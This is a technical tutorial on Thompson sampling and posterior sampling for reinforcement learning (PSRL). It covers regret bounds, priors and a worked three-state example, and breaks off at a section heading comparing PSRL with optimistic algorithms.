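# Thompson sampling and posterior sampling in reinforcement learning: regret guarantees and the cost of planning

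## The learning problem, regret and Thompson's rule

Reinforcement learning is machine learning by trial and error. A program, called the learner or the agent, acts in an environment whose workings it does not know, receives rewards, and has to find out which actions earn the most. It sees only the consequences of the actions it takes, so the action that looks best so far may not be the best one, and trying the alternatives can mean less reward in the meantime.

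Thompson sampling dates from 1933 and is one of the oldest ways of handling this conflict. The learner keeps a probability distribution over the ways the environment might work, draws one possibility from it at random, and acts as if that possibility were true. After each new observation, the learner updates the distribution by Bayes' rule. Statisticians call the updated distribution the posterior, and researchers who apply the idea to long chains of decisions usually call the method posterior sampling.

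### Markov decision processes

Most of the theory models the environment as a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, rewards, and next-state probabilities that depend only on the current state and action. In an episodic MDP, the agent interacts with the environment in episodes of fixed length, and the environment resets after each one. In the results, S and A are the numbers of states and actions, H is the number of steps in an episode, K is the number of episodes, and T = KH is the total number of steps.

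At step h the learner observes a state s, chooses an action a, and receives a reward between 0 and 1 with mean r_h(s, a). The environment then moves to state s' with probability P_h(s' | s, a). The subscript h allows rewards and probabilities to change during an episode, as traffic on a road changes between morning and noon. If they do not change, the learner can pool what it observes at different steps.

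A policy is a rule that names an action for every state and step. The value function V_h(s) is the expected reward from step h to the end of the episode, starting in state s and following the best policy. The Q-value Q_h(s, a) is the same quantity when the learner takes action a first and follows the best policy afterwards. A superscript, as in V_h^π, marks the value of some other policy π. The Bellman equation ties these quantities together:

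Q_h(s, a) = r_h(s, a) + Σ_{s'} P_h(s' | s, a) · V_{h+1}(s'), with V_h(s) = max_a Q_h(s, a) and V_{H+1}(s) = 0.

The value of an action is its immediate reward plus the average value of the next state. Nothing follows the last step, so we can compute its values first and work backwards. This procedure, called backward induction, is the standard method of planning, which means computing the best policy for a fully specified model.

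Consider three states in a row, two actions and H = 3. The learner starts in state 1. The action "stay" leaves it where it is and pays 0.1 in state 1 and nothing in state 2. The action "advance" pays nothing and moves the learner one state to the right with probability 0.8; otherwise it does not move. In state 3 either action pays 1, and the learner remains there. Backward induction gives these values:

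| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| State 1 | 0.68 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| State 2 | 1.76 | 0.80 | 0 |
| State 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

At step 3 only the immediate reward counts. At step 2, advancing from state 2 is worth 0.8 × 1 = 0.8. At step 1, staying in state 1 is worth 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3, while advancing is worth 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, so the best policy advances. If the attempt fails, the policy stays in state 1 at step 2, because too little time remains to reach state 3 and collect a reward there.

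All this assumes that the learner knows an advance succeeds with probability 0.8. Suppose it does not, and call the unknown probability p. Advancing at step 1 is then worth p² + 0.2(1 − p), which exceeds 0.3 only when p is above about 0.43. If the first few attempts happen to fail, a learner that always acts on its best estimate will settle in state 1, collect 0.3 per episode instead of 0.68, and never gather the data that would correct the estimate.

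### Thompson's rule on a two-armed bandit

An MDP with one state and one step per episode is a bandit problem. The learner chooses among A arms, each with its own unknown probability of paying off, and its choices don't affect the next round. William R. Thompson studied this case with two medical treatments in mind. *On the Theory of Apportionment* (Thompson, 1935) restated a proposal from a 1933 article. If P is the current probability that treatment 1 is better than treatment 2, the proposal was to give treatment 1 to a share P of the patients, rather than split them evenly up to some point and then drop one treatment.

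Thompson justified his rule as a balance of risks. The chance of assigning treatment 1 when it is the worse one is P(1 − P), and the chance of the opposite mistake is the same, so the total chance of error is 2P(1 − P). For a single patient, always giving the favoured treatment is safer. With P = 0.7, it errs 30% of the time, against 42% for Thompson's rule. The extra errors provide information, which helps only if more patients follow.

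The modern form of the rule needs a distribution for each arm's success rate, and the Beta distribution is the convenient choice. Beta(1, 1) treats every rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After some plays, the posterior is Beta(a, b), where a is the number of successes plus one and b is the number of failures plus one, and its mean is a/(a + b). Each round has three steps:

1. Draw one success rate at random from each arm's Beta distribution.
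2. Play the arm with the larger draw.
3. Add 1 to that arm's a after a success, or to its b after a failure.

Thompson worked out the odds for a case in which arm 1 has two successes and three failures, so its distribution is Beta(3, 4), and arm 2 has a single failure, which gives Beta(1, 2). The probability that arm 1 is better is 9/14, or about 0.64. Arm 1's draw is larger with the same probability, so the learner plays arm 1 with that probability without having to calculate it. If the draws are 0.38 for arm 1 and 0.45 for arm 2, the learner plays arm 2. If arm 2 succeeds, its distribution becomes Beta(2, 2) and the chance of playing arm 1 next time drops to 0.40. If it fails, its distribution becomes Beta(1, 3) and that chance rises to 0.76.

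Thompson had no computer, so he built a machine from a cardboard box and ball bearings. For the case above, it would hold six white balls and two dull ones. Thompson shuffled the balls, let them line up, and chose treatment 1 if four white balls appeared before two dull ones, which happens with probability 9/14. He also used the machine to simulate a trial with 40 patients in which treatment 1 always failed and treatment 2 failed half the time. In four runs of this trial, the machine assigned treatment 1 to 5, 9, 7 and 5 patients.

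*A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) illustrates how the rule explores with a three-arm example. One arm has succeeded in 600 of 1,000 plays, another in 400 of 1,000, and a third in two of five. A greedy learner, which always plays the arm with the highest estimate, would stay with the first arm almost indefinitely. A popular fix, ε-greedy exploration, plays a uniformly random arm in a small fraction ε of rounds. Half of the plays that this diverts from the first arm go to the second, which has almost no chance of being the best. Thompson sampling plays the three arms with probabilities of about 0.82, 0 and 0.18.

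The draw in step 1 is a success rate, not a simulated success or failure. A learner that instead simulated one outcome for each of the two well-tried arms, and broke ties at random, would keep choosing the worse one about 40% of the time, no matter how much data it had.

### Regret

Regret is the total expected reward that a learner loses compared with always following the best policy. If the learner follows policy π_k in episode k, which begins in state s_k, then

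Regret = Σ_{k=1}^{K} [V_1(s_k) − V_1^{π_k}(s_k)].

In the three-state example, a learner that always stays in state 1 loses 0.38 per episode, so its regret grows in proportion to K. The regret of a learner that eventually finds the best policy grows more slowly than K. Most regret bounds in this field grow with √K, so the bound on average loss per episode shrinks like 1/√K.

Since regret depends on the environment, a guarantee has to state which environments it covers. Bayesian regret is the average over environments drawn from the learner's prior, its starting distribution. A worst-case regret bound holds for every environment in some class, whatever the prior. Osband and Van Roy (2017) point out in *Why is Posterior Sampling Better than Optimism for Reinforcement Learning?* that a worst-case bound implies the same Bayesian bound for any prior over that class, but a Bayesian bound does not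 in general imply a worst-case one. If the prior gives a particular environment a probability of 1/100, the regret there can be at most 100 times the Bayesian regret. A continuous prior gives every single environment probability zero, so a Bayesian bound guarantees nothing about any one of them.

The two measures can also change differently over time for the same algorithm. Russo and colleagues ran Thompson sampling ten thousand times on arms with success rates of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, and ten thousand times on arms with rates drawn uniformly at random. Regret was lower on the fixed arms early on and higher later. Choosing the worse of two arms with similar rates loses little reward, but telling them apart takes longer.

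Thompson sampling with Beta priors has worst-case expected regret of order √(AT log T) in bandits, according to the survey *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* by Belomestny, Gasnikov and colleagues (2026). MDPs are harder, and the gap between Bayesian and worst-case results for them has shaped much of the research on posterior sampling.

The main alternative to sampling is optimism, which means exploring by acting on value estimates deliberately set at or above the truth. In a bandit, the learner adds to each arm's observed average a bonus that shrinks with the number of plays n, such as √(2 log T / n), and plays the arm with the highest total. With T = 10,000, an arm with two successes in five plays scores 0.4 + 1.92, and an arm with 600 in 1,000 scores 0.6 + 0.14. The optimistic learner therefore certainly plays the barely tried arm, whereas Thompson sampling would play it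 18% of the time. The learner gains whether the arm turns out to be good or its estimate comes down. In an MDP, a typical optimistic algorithm builds a set of models consistent with the data before each episode, then searches jointly for the model and policy with the highest value. Optimism has set the standard for worst-case guarantees, and the results for posterior sampling are best compared with it.

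### The regret no algorithm can avoid

The minimax rate is the smallest worst-case growth of regret that any algorithm can achieve. For tabular MDPs, which have finitely many states and actions and no further structure, the rate is √(SAH³K), or H√(SAT), if the dynamics may change from step to step. If the dynamics are fixed, the lower bound is √(SAH²K), or √(HSAT). These expressions omit constants and logarithmic factors.

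Darwiche Domingues, Ménard and colleagues (2020), in *Episodic Reinforcement Learning in Finite MDPs*, proved both lower bounds with a family of environments that behave like one large bandit. The learner begins in a waiting state and chooses when to leave it. It then moves down a tree of states to a leaf and takes an action there. This leads with probability 1/2 to a good state, which gives a reward of 1 per step for the rest of the episode, and otherwise to a bad state, which gives no reward. A single combination of step, leaf and action raises the probability of reaching the good state by a small ε.

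There are about HSA combinations to test, and K episodes allow about K/(HSA) tries of each. Detecting a difference of ε takes about 1/ε² tries, so a difference of about √(HSA/K) goes undetected. Missing the right combination adds about Hε regret per episode, or about H√(HSAK) = √(SAH³K) over K episodes. If the dynamics are the same at every step, it no longer matters when the agent leaves, so only about SA combinations remain and the bound shrinks by a factor of √H. Belomestny and colleagues explain the same factor by noting that an MDP whose dynamics change with the step is equivalent to one with fixed dynamics and H copies of every state.

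These bounds describe long runs. Rewards never exceed 1 per step, so no learner can lose more than HK, and below about SAH episodes this trivial limit is smaller than √(SAH³K). *Settling the Sample Complexity of Online Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) proves that an optimistic algorithm attains the smaller of the two, up to logarithmic factors, for every number of episodes. UCBVI (2017), the first algorithm to reach the √(SAH³K) rate, was guaranteed to do so only after roughly S³AH³ episodes, which is 32 million for 10 states, 4 actions and 20 steps.

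### Reading bounds from different papers

Some authors write T for the number of episodes and others for the total number of steps, so the same formula can stand for different amounts of regret. T counts episodes in the work of Darwiche Domingues and colleagues, but steps in that of Belomestny and colleagues and in *Q-learning with Posterior Sampling* (Agrawal, Agrawal and Azati, 2025). The table converts their expressions, all of which appear in discussions of minimax regret.

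| Expression as printed | Source | T counts | Dynamics | In K | With T = KH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| √(H³SAT), lower bound | Darwiche Domingues and colleagues | episodes | may change | √(SAH³K) | H√(SAT) |
| √(H²SAT), lower bound | Darwiche Domingues and colleagues | episodes | fixed | √(SAH²K) | √(HSAT) |
| √(H²SAT), lower bound | Belomestny and colleagues | steps | may change | √(SAH³K) | H√(SAT) |
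| √(H³SAT), upper bound for a basic UCBVI | Belomestny and colleagues | steps | may change | √(SAH⁴K) | H√(HSAT) |
| H√(SAT), lower bound | Agrawal and colleagues | steps | may change | √(SAH³K) | H√(SAT) |

The rate √(H³SAT) is the best possible when a paper uses T for the number of episodes, but it is loose by a factor of √H when T is the total number of steps. With 10 states, 4 actions, 20 steps per episode and 100,000 episodes, it is about 179,000 under the first definition and 800,000 under the second. These figures compare growth rates and do not predict losses in an actual run, because they omit constants that can be far from 1. The constant in the proved lower bound for changing dynamics, for example, is 1/(48√6), less than a hundredth. Every bound in the later sections uses T = KH, the total number of steps.

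### From one rate to a whole environment

In a bandit, Thompson's rule leaves few design choices. In each round, the learner samples a new success rate for each arm and plays the arm with the largest one. In an MDP, the designer must choose what to sample, how long to use each sample, and how to select actions from it. The methods in the literature differ mainly in these choices.

The learner can sample a complete model of the environment, with all its rewards and next-state probabilities. It can also sample a value function directly, or only the Q-values of the actions available in the current state.

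Another choice is how long to keep the sample. PSRL, the best-known method, keeps one sampled model for a whole episode. The algorithm of Agrawal and colleagues instead draws new Q-values at every step. Keeping a sample longer lets the learner carry out a plan whose reward comes only after several steps, such as the two advances needed to reach state 3 in the example.

A learner that samples a model must solve it before choosing an action. In the three-state example, the learner might draw p = 0.5 from its beliefs, run backward induction, find that advancing is worth 0.35 and staying 0.3, and advance. With three states this takes a few multiplications, but in large environments it can require more computation than any other part of the method. A learner that samples Q-values instead skips this step and plays the action with the largest sampled value.

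## Running PSRL step by step

Posterior sampling for reinforcement learning (PSRL) applies Thompson's rule to whole environments. The learner keeps a probability distribution over MDPs, and each episode has four steps:

1. Update the distribution with the data from earlier episodes.
2. Draw one MDP from it at random.
3. Compute the best policy for that MDP.
4. Follow this policy to the end of the episode and record what happens.

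*Minimax-Optimality of Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning* (Goo and Hong, 2026) calls this procedure "vanilla PSRL" to distinguish it from variants that change the draw or combine several draws.

### Beliefs about next states and rewards

In a tabular MDP, each state-action pair has its own list of S next-state probabilities, called a row. The usual belief about a row is a Dirichlet distribution, which extends the Beta distribution to more than two outcomes. It has one positive parameter α_i for each next state i, and its density at the probabilities θ_1, …, θ_S is proportional to the product of θ_i^(α_i − 1) over all i.

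Suppose the learner has seen next state i follow this pair N_i times. The likelihood of those observations is the product of θ_i^(N_i) over all next states i. Multiplying the prior by this likelihood and normalizing gives another Dirichlet distribution, with parameters α_i + N_i, so the learner applies Bayes' rule by adding 1 to a counter after each transition. The posterior mean probability of next state i is its parameter divided by the sum of all the parameters.

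Drawing a row is almost as easy. Dearden, Friedman and Andre describe the standard method in *Model based Bayesian Exploration*. For each next state, you draw a number from a Gamma distribution whose shape is that state's parameter, then divide each number by the total. For example, draws of 1.5, 3.0 and 0.5 become probabilities of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1.

For rewards of 0 or 1, the learner can use the Beta distribution, as in a bandit. For other rewards, a Gaussian belief about the mean is common. If the prior has mean 0 and variance 1, and the noise in each reward also has variance 1, then n rewards with sum R give a posterior with mean R/(n + 1) and variance 1/(n + 1). If the learner doesn't know the noise variance either, it can use a normal-gamma prior.

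### One episode by hand

Take the three-state environment from the previous section. This time the learner knows none of the probabilities, and every reward is either 0 or 1. Staying in state 1 pays off 10% of the time, both actions in state 3 always pay off, and nothing else does. The prior is Dirichlet(1, 1, 1) for every row and Beta(1, 1) for every mean reward. The dynamics are the same at every step, so the learner pools its data across steps. After four episodes, it might have these records:

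| State and action | Moves to states 1, 2, 3 | Dirichlet posterior | Payoffs | Beta posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, stay | 6, 0, 0 | (7, 1, 1) | 1 of 6 | (2, 6) |
| 1, advance | 2, 2, 0 | (3, 3, 1) | 0 of 4 | (1, 5) |
| 2, stay | 0, 1, 0 | (1, 2, 1) | 0 of 1 | (1, 2) |
| 2, advance | 0, 0, 1 | (1, 1, 2) | 0 of 1 | (1, 2) |
| 3, stay | none | (1, 1, 1) | none | (1, 1) |
| 3, advance | none | (1, 1, 1) | none | (1, 1) |

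At the start of episode 5, the learner draws one row and one mean reward from each of these posteriors. The next table shows one possible draw and the Q-values that backward induction computes from it. Every episode begins in state 1, so only that state needs values at step 1.

| State and action | Sampled next-state probabilities | Sampled mean reward | Q at step 3 | Q at step 2 | Q at step 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
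| 1, stay | 0.80, 0.05, 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.200 | 0.495 | 0.826 |
| 1, advance | 0.30, 0.60, 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.100 | 0.420 | 0.878 |
| 2, stay | 0.20, 0.50, 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.300 | 0.730 | |
| 2, advance | 0.10, 0.20, 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.200 | 0.840 | |
| 3, stay | 0.30, 0.30, 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.400 | 0.870 | |
| 3, advance | 0.50, 0.10, 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.800 | 1.250 | |

At step 3, the Q-values are just the sampled rewards, so the best values of the three states are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.8. At step 2, advancing from state 2 is worth 0.20 + 0.10 × 0.2 + 0.20 × 0.3 + 0.70 × 0.8 = 0.84. At step 1, advancing from state 1 is worth 0.10 + 0.30 × 0.495 + 0.60 × 0.84 + 0.10 × 1.25 = 0.878, which is more than staying is worth. The policy therefore advances at step 1. At step 2, it advances from states 2 and 3 and stays in state 1. At step 3, it advances only from state 3.

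The sampled model is wrong in many details. For instance, the two actions in state 3 are actually identical, and neither leads out of it. But the model assigns a high reward to a state the learner has never visited, which is enough to send the learner there. Planning in the average model, with every row and reward set to its posterior mean, gives 0.844 for staying and 0.832 for advancing, so a learner that used only its best estimates would have stayed.

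Suppose both advances succeed, which happens 64% of the time, and the learner collects a reward of 1 in state 3. The parameters for advancing then become (3, 4, 1) in state 1, (1, 1, 3) in state 2 and (1, 1, 2) in state 3. The corresponding reward beliefs become Beta(1, 6), Beta(1, 3) and Beta(2, 1). The learner discards the sampled model and draws a new one for episode 6.

### Choosing the prior

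Before episode 5, the posterior in the example gave "advance" a 1 in 7 chance of jumping from state 1 to state 3, which never happens. The data soon correct this when there are three states, but with 1,000 states, a Dirichlet prior with every parameter equal to 1 has the weight of 1,000 imaginary observations. After 100 real transitions, all to the same state, the posterior mean for that state is only 101/1,100, or about 9%.

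Dearden and colleagues dealt with this by using a sparse prior, which predicts as if only the next states seen so far were possible, apart from a small probability reserved for new ones. A simpler remedy is to set every parameter to 1/S, as Osband, Van Roy and Russo did in their simulations for *(More) Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Posterior Sampling* (2013). The whole prior then weighs as much as one observation, and the same 100 transitions give a posterior mean of 99%.

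These priors treat the rows as independent, so data about one row never change the beliefs about another. The rows stay independent after every update, which conveniently lets the learner handle each one separately. But this can waste data. Suppose the designer knows that "advance" succeeds with the same probability in states 1 and 2 and otherwise leaves the learner where it is. By the end of episode 5, the learner has seen five successes in seven attempts across the two states, and a single Beta(6, 3) belief covers both rows.

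In larger systems, known structure can greatly reduce the number of probabilities to learn. *Near-optimal Reinforcement Learning in Factored MDPs* (Osband and Van Roy, 2014) gives the example of a production line in which each machine can be influenced only by its direct neighbours. Five machines with ten conditions each have 100,000 joint states and, for every action, ten billion next-state probabilities. If each machine's next condition depends only on its own condition and those of its neighbours, that number falls to 32,000. The PSRL algorithm stays the same because the prior encodes the structure, but solving the sampled model can still take exponential time in the worst case.

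A prior can also link similar states. *Posterior Sampling Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes for Continuous Control* (2026) describes a version of PSRL for environments whose states are vectors of real numbers. A Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions, represents beliefs about how the next state depends on the current state and action, so an observation at one point also informs predictions nearby. The posterior has a closed form, and PSRL draws a whole function from it at the start of each episode.

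### A confident but wrong prior

A prior can do harm if it makes the truth look very unlikely. Suppose again that the learner in the three-state example knows everything except the success probability p of "advance". It advances at step 1 only when its sampled p is above about 0.43. With a uniform prior, the chance of this in the first episode is 57%. With a Beta(1, 20) prior, which is equivalent to a uniform prior followed by 19 failed attempts, the chance is 0.57 to the 20th power, or about 1 in 81,000. The learner stays in state 1 for tens of thousands of episodes, collecting no evidence about p. Even if it then advanced twice and succeeded both times, the chance would rise only to about 1 in 1,700.

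Liu and Li (2015), in *On the Prior Sensitivity of Thompson Sampling*, worked out how the prior affects regret for a bandit with two arms and two candidate models. In their hard case, arm 2 gives a reward half the time under both models, so playing it reveals nothing about which model is true. Arm 1 gives a reward slightly more often than arm 2 under the true model and slightly less often under the false one. If the true model has prior probability q, the learner at first plays arm 1 in only a fraction q of the rounds. When q is small, the regret grows like √(T/q), provided that no single reward is nearly enough to identify the true model. Lowering q from 1/2 to 1/200 multiplies this expression by ten. When q is close to 1, the regret is of order √((1 − q)T), so a good prior reduces regret. Matching lower bounds show that neither rate can be improved in general.

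Vague priors carry less risk. Russo and colleagues simulated three arms whose success rates came from Beta(1, 50), Beta(1, 100) and Beta(1, 200) distributions. A uniform prior, under which such low rates are improbable, raised regret and delayed learning, but the learner still explored. *Contextual Thompson Sampling via Generation of Missing Data* (2025) points out that the usual worst-case bounds for Thompson sampling assume diffuse priors, and that for the worst combination of prior and environment the average loss per round may never shrink to zero.

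A designer who is unsure whether to use an informative prior or a flat one should therefore widen the informative one. Every outcome that might occur should have a positive prior probability, because no amount of data can raise a probability of zero.

### Priors learned from earlier tasks

A learner often faces many similar tasks, such as recommending products to one group of customers after another, and can use the earlier tasks to set its prior. For online advertising, Russo and colleagues suggest simply fitting a Beta distribution to the click rates of past advertisements that resemble the new one. In their example the fit is Beta(1, 100), which gives less than a 1% chance of a click rate above 5%. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) does something similar for MDPs. It uses previously recorded data to update a Gaussian prior over rewards and a Dirichlet prior over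 transitions before the learner takes its first action.

In *Prior-Aligned Meta-RL*, Zhou, Chen and Chen (2025) study how to learn the prior across tasks. Their method samples Q-values instead of models. It assumes that each task's optimal Q-values are a linear function of known features, with coefficients drawn from a Gaussian distribution shared by all tasks. The first few tasks use a generic prior. For each later task, the method estimates the coefficients of every earlier task by least squares and uses their average as the prior mean.

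A more elaborate version also estimates the Gaussian's covariance, which describes how much tasks differ and in which directions. With few tasks, this estimate may be too narrow, which would create the confident but wrong prior described above, so the method widens it.

The method's extra regret is measured against an oracle that knows the true shared prior. Over J tasks of K episodes each, it is at most of order H⁴S^(3/2)√(AKJ) if the covariance is known, so the bound per task shrinks like 1/√J. If the method also has to learn the covariance, K becomes K³ under the root. The guarantee improves on a generic prior after about H² tasks in the first case and K²H² in the second. With H = 10 steps per episode and K = 100 episodes per task, that is 100 tasks in the first case and a million in the second, ignoring constants and logarithms. In simulations of a recommendation system, both versions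 came close to the oracle after a short period of exploration, so the second guarantee is probably much too pessimistic.

*Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning* (2021) proves that, in a bandit with T rounds, replacing the true prior with another, such as a learned one, reduces Thompson sampling's expected total reward by at most 2T²Bδ. Here B is the largest possible gap between the arms' mean payoffs, and δ is the largest difference between the probabilities the two priors assign to the same event. No learner can lose more than TB, so over 100 rounds the bound is informative only if δ is below 0.005.

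### When no formula gives the posterior

Goo and Hong allow priors in which any reward or transition may be correlated with any other, and they note that this may make exact inference difficult. But PSRL needs only one posterior sample per episode, and several methods can produce an approximate sample.

Markov chain Monte Carlo methods produce a draw by making a long series of small random changes to a model. Osband and colleagues suggest one such method, Metropolis–Hastings, which accepts or rejects each proposed change according to how probable the new model is compared with the old one. Gibbs sampling, another such method, redraws one parameter at a time with the others fixed. The Laplace approximation finds the most probable model and draws from a Gaussian centred on it, with a spread set by how sharply the posterior falls away around that model. Bootstrapping draws a random model from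 the prior, resamples the recorded data with replacement, and fits a model to the resampled data with a penalty for differing from the random one.

Russo and colleagues compared these methods with exact Thompson sampling on problems where exact sampling is possible. Performance was similar, though Laplace did slightly worse on a three-armed bandit and bootstrapping did slightly worse on a route-finding problem. In their basic form, the methods reprocess all past data for every draw, so they slow down as data accumulate.

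*Cognitive Models and AI Algorithms Provide Templates for Designing Language Agents* (2026) describes a much looser approximation, in which a large language model performs every step. The "posterior" is a text that describes what the agent knows and what remains uncertain. At the start of each episode, the model uses this text to write one plausible description of the environment. It then chooses the actions that would be best if that description were true, and revises the text after the episode. This extends PSRL to tasks that can't be written down as a table, but the revisions need not follow Bayes' rule, so guarantees for exact sampling do not apply.

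### From Bayesian Dynamic Programming to PSRL

In a chapter on Bayesian reinforcement learning, Vlassis traces the idea of using Bayesian methods to control systems with uncertain transition probabilities to operations research in the 1950s and 1960s. In 1999, Dearden and colleagues showed how to maintain a posterior over MDPs with little more computation than a single estimate requires. They sampled several models, solved all of them, and used the spread of the resulting Q-values to estimate how much the learner could gain from learning more about each action.

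Strens (2000), in *A Bayesian Framework for Reinforcement Learning*, simplified this to a single sampled model and kept it for a whole trial. Strens called the method Bayesian DP (dynamic programming), and researchers now call it PSRL. Strens argued for keeping the sample mainly because it makes exploration consistent, since the learner tests one hypothesis through a coherent course of action before generating another. For next states, Strens used a strict sparse prior that allowed only one possibility beyond those already seen.

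Strens's method did well on three small test problems. In one of them, a maze, a hand-designed exploration rule earned about twice as much reward in the first phase of learning, but by the eighth phase Strens's method earned slightly more, 1,864 against 1,856. Strens argued that the method converges to the best policy, but gave no bound on how much reward it loses while learning.

For the next decade, researchers treated the method mainly as a heuristic. The Bayesian algorithms that did have guarantees relied on optimism. BOSS, for example, merged many sampled models into a single optimistic one. In 2013, Osband and colleagues showed that optimism was unnecessary by proving a Bayesian regret bound for the original algorithm, with one sample per episode. The bound holds for any prior. They also gave the method its present name.

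### Why PSRL is not Bayes-optimal

Osband and colleagues dropped the word "Bayesian" from the name because PSRL is neither Bayes-optimal nor a direct approximation of the Bayes-optimal policy. A Bayes-optimal learner earns the highest possible expected reward over all K episodes, averaged over the prior. To do this, it must consider how each observation would change its beliefs and how the new beliefs would change its later choices. Formally, it solves a much larger MDP in which each state combines a state of the original MDP with the learner's current beliefs.

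In the three-state example, those beliefs are the full table of counts. Each step has 12 possible combinations of action, next state and payoff, so four episodes allow 12¹², or almost nine trillion, histories. Many of them lead to the same counts, but the problem soon becomes intractable. For bandits with independent arms and discounted rewards, the Gittins index gives the exact solution, but it does not extend to more complicated problems.

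PSRL leaves out this calculation. It chooses each policy with the probability that it is the best one, without considering the value of the information the policy would produce. Russo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a bandit in which one of k arms pays 1 and the others pay nothing, and each arm is equally likely to be the winner. An extra arm pays 1/(2θ), where θ is the number of the winning arm, so a single play reveals the winner. Thompson sampling never plays the extra arm, because it pays at most 1/2 and so cannot be the best. With k = 100, Thompson sampling needs 50.5 tries on average to find the winner, whereas playing the extra arm once gives up less than 1 in reward.

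More computation would not close this gap, because PSRL never plays the revealing arm even when its sampling and planning are perfect. A true approximation, by contrast, approaches the exact answer as its errors shrink. Drawing more models does not help either. Strens considered averaging the returns predicted by several sampled models and choosing the action with the highest average. This brings the learner closer to exploiting what it already knows, and Strens warned that it might disrupt consistent exploration.

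PSRL can also explore too much. It does not account for how many episodes remain, so it still acts on a random draw from the posterior in the last episode, when new information is no longer useful. A Bayes-optimal learner would instead follow the policy with the highest expected reward in that episode.

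## What PSRL loses on average over its prior

PSRL is not Bayes-optimal, but researchers have proved that its Bayesian regret per episode shrinks towards zero. The proofs assume that the learner samples exactly from its posterior and solves each sampled MDP exactly.

In 2013, Osband and colleagues proved the first bound, which is of order HS√(AT) for tabular MDPs with fixed dynamics. The minimax rate for such MDPs is √(HSAT), so the bound was too large by a factor of √(SH), or about 14 with 20 states and 10 steps per episode. Between 2017 and 2026, researchers removed this excess in stages by improving the analysis, without changing the algorithm.

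### The sampled MDP as a stand-in for the true one

Let M* be the true MDP, M_k the MDP that the learner samples at the start of episode k, and π* and π_k the best policies in each. Let V(M, π) be the expected reward of policy π over one episode in M. The regret in episode k is then

V(M*, π*) − V(M*, π_k).

This is hard to bound directly, because the learner may never have followed π* and so may have no data on what it earns.

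Osband and colleagues solved this problem with a result called the posterior sampling lemma. Because PSRL draws M_k from the posterior, M_k and M* have the same distribution given the history. Any quantity g that depends only on one MDP and the history therefore has the same expected value for both:

E[g(M*) | history] = E[g(M_k) | history].

The lemma doesn't imply that the sample is close to the truth. Early in learning, the two MDPs can be very different.

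Now let g be the value of the best policy in a given MDP. This is V(M*, π*) for the true MDP and V(M_k, π_k) for the sampled one. The two are equal on average, so we can swap one for the other, and the expected regret becomes the expected value of

V(M_k, π_k) − V(M*, π_k).

This step, known as regret equivalence, eliminates π* and leaves the reward that the sampled model predicts for π_k minus the reward that π_k earns.

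The three-state environment shows how the swap works. Suppose the learner knows everything except the success probability p of "advance", which is equally likely to be 0.8 or 0.2. If p is 0.8, the best policy advances and earns 0.68. If p is 0.2, the best policy stays in state 1 and earns 0.30, while the policy that advances earns 0.20. In the first episode, the four combinations of true and sampled p are equally likely:

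| True p | Sampled p | Actual regret | Predicted minus actual reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.38 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.10 | 0.48 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | | 0.12 | 0.12 |

The last two columns differ in individual cases, but their averages are equal. When the learner wrongly stays in state 1, it loses 0.38 without any surprise, because staying earns exactly what the model predicted. When it wrongly advances, the surprise is larger than the regret, which makes the averages equal.

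### Adding up one-step errors

The gap between predicted and actual reward comes from errors in the sampled model at the states the learner visits. At step 1, the sampled model may have the wrong mean reward and the wrong next-state probabilities. The rest of the gap is the same kind of difference at step 2, starting from the state the learner really reaches. Repeating this argument until the end of the episode gives

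V(M_k, π_k) − V(M*, π_k) = E Σ_h [(r_k − r*) + Σ_{s'} (P_k(s') − P*(s')) · V_k(s')].

Here r_k and P_k are the mean reward and next-state probabilities in the sampled model for the state and action at step h, and r* and P* are the true ones. V_k(s') is the value of next state s' in the sampled model. The expectation is over the states that π_k visits in the true environment. Each term of the sum is called a one-step Bellman error.

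In the third row of the table, the sampled p is too high by 0.6. In the sampled model, state 2 has value 0.80 and state 1 has value 0.20, so the error at step 1 is 0.6 × (0.80 − 0.20) = 0.36. The learner then reaches state 2 with the true probability, 0.2. The error there is 0.6 × (1 − 0) = 0.6, which adds 0.12 on average. The total is 0.48, as in the table.

These errors shrink because they involve only the state-action pairs that the learner visits, and each visit adds data about that pair. To bound how fast they shrink, Osband and colleagues defined, for each episode, a confidence set of MDPs that fit the data so far. For every state-action pair, the next-state probabilities of an MDP in this set differ from the observed frequencies by a total of at most about √(S/n), where n is the number of earlier visits to the pair. A similar condition applies to the rewards. The learner never computes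 this set, which is used only in the proof.

In each episode, the true MDP lies outside the confidence set with probability at most 1/K. The set depends only on the history, so by the posterior sampling lemma the sampled MDP lies outside it with the same probability. An episode in which either MDP lies outside the set adds at most H to the regret, so over all K episodes these cases add at most 2H to the expected regret.

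In the other episodes, next-state values are at most H, so the Bellman error after n visits is at most of order H√(S/n). To bound the total error, we sum 1/√n over all visits. A state-action pair with n visits contributes about 2√n, and the sum over all pairs is largest when the visits are spread evenly. With SA pairs and T steps, that gives SA × 2√(T/(SA)) = 2√(SAT). PSRL updates its beliefs only between episodes, so the counts are slightly out of date during an episode, but this changes the result only by a constant factor and a lower-order term.

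Multiplying the parts gives H × √S × √(SAT) = HS√(AT), which equals S√(AH³K). For an environment with 20 states, 4 actions, 10 steps per episode and 10,000 episodes, this is about 126,000, ignoring constants and logarithms. That exceeds the trivial bound HK = 100,000, so the bound is uninformative here. It drops below HK after S²AH = 16,000 episodes.

The bound holds for any prior over such MDPs, including priors under which different states are dependent. But the argument makes the bound larger than necessary. It covers every possible set of next-state values, which adds a factor of √S, and it allows an error proportional to H at every step of every episode, which adds a factor of √H.

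### PSRL compared with optimistic algorithms

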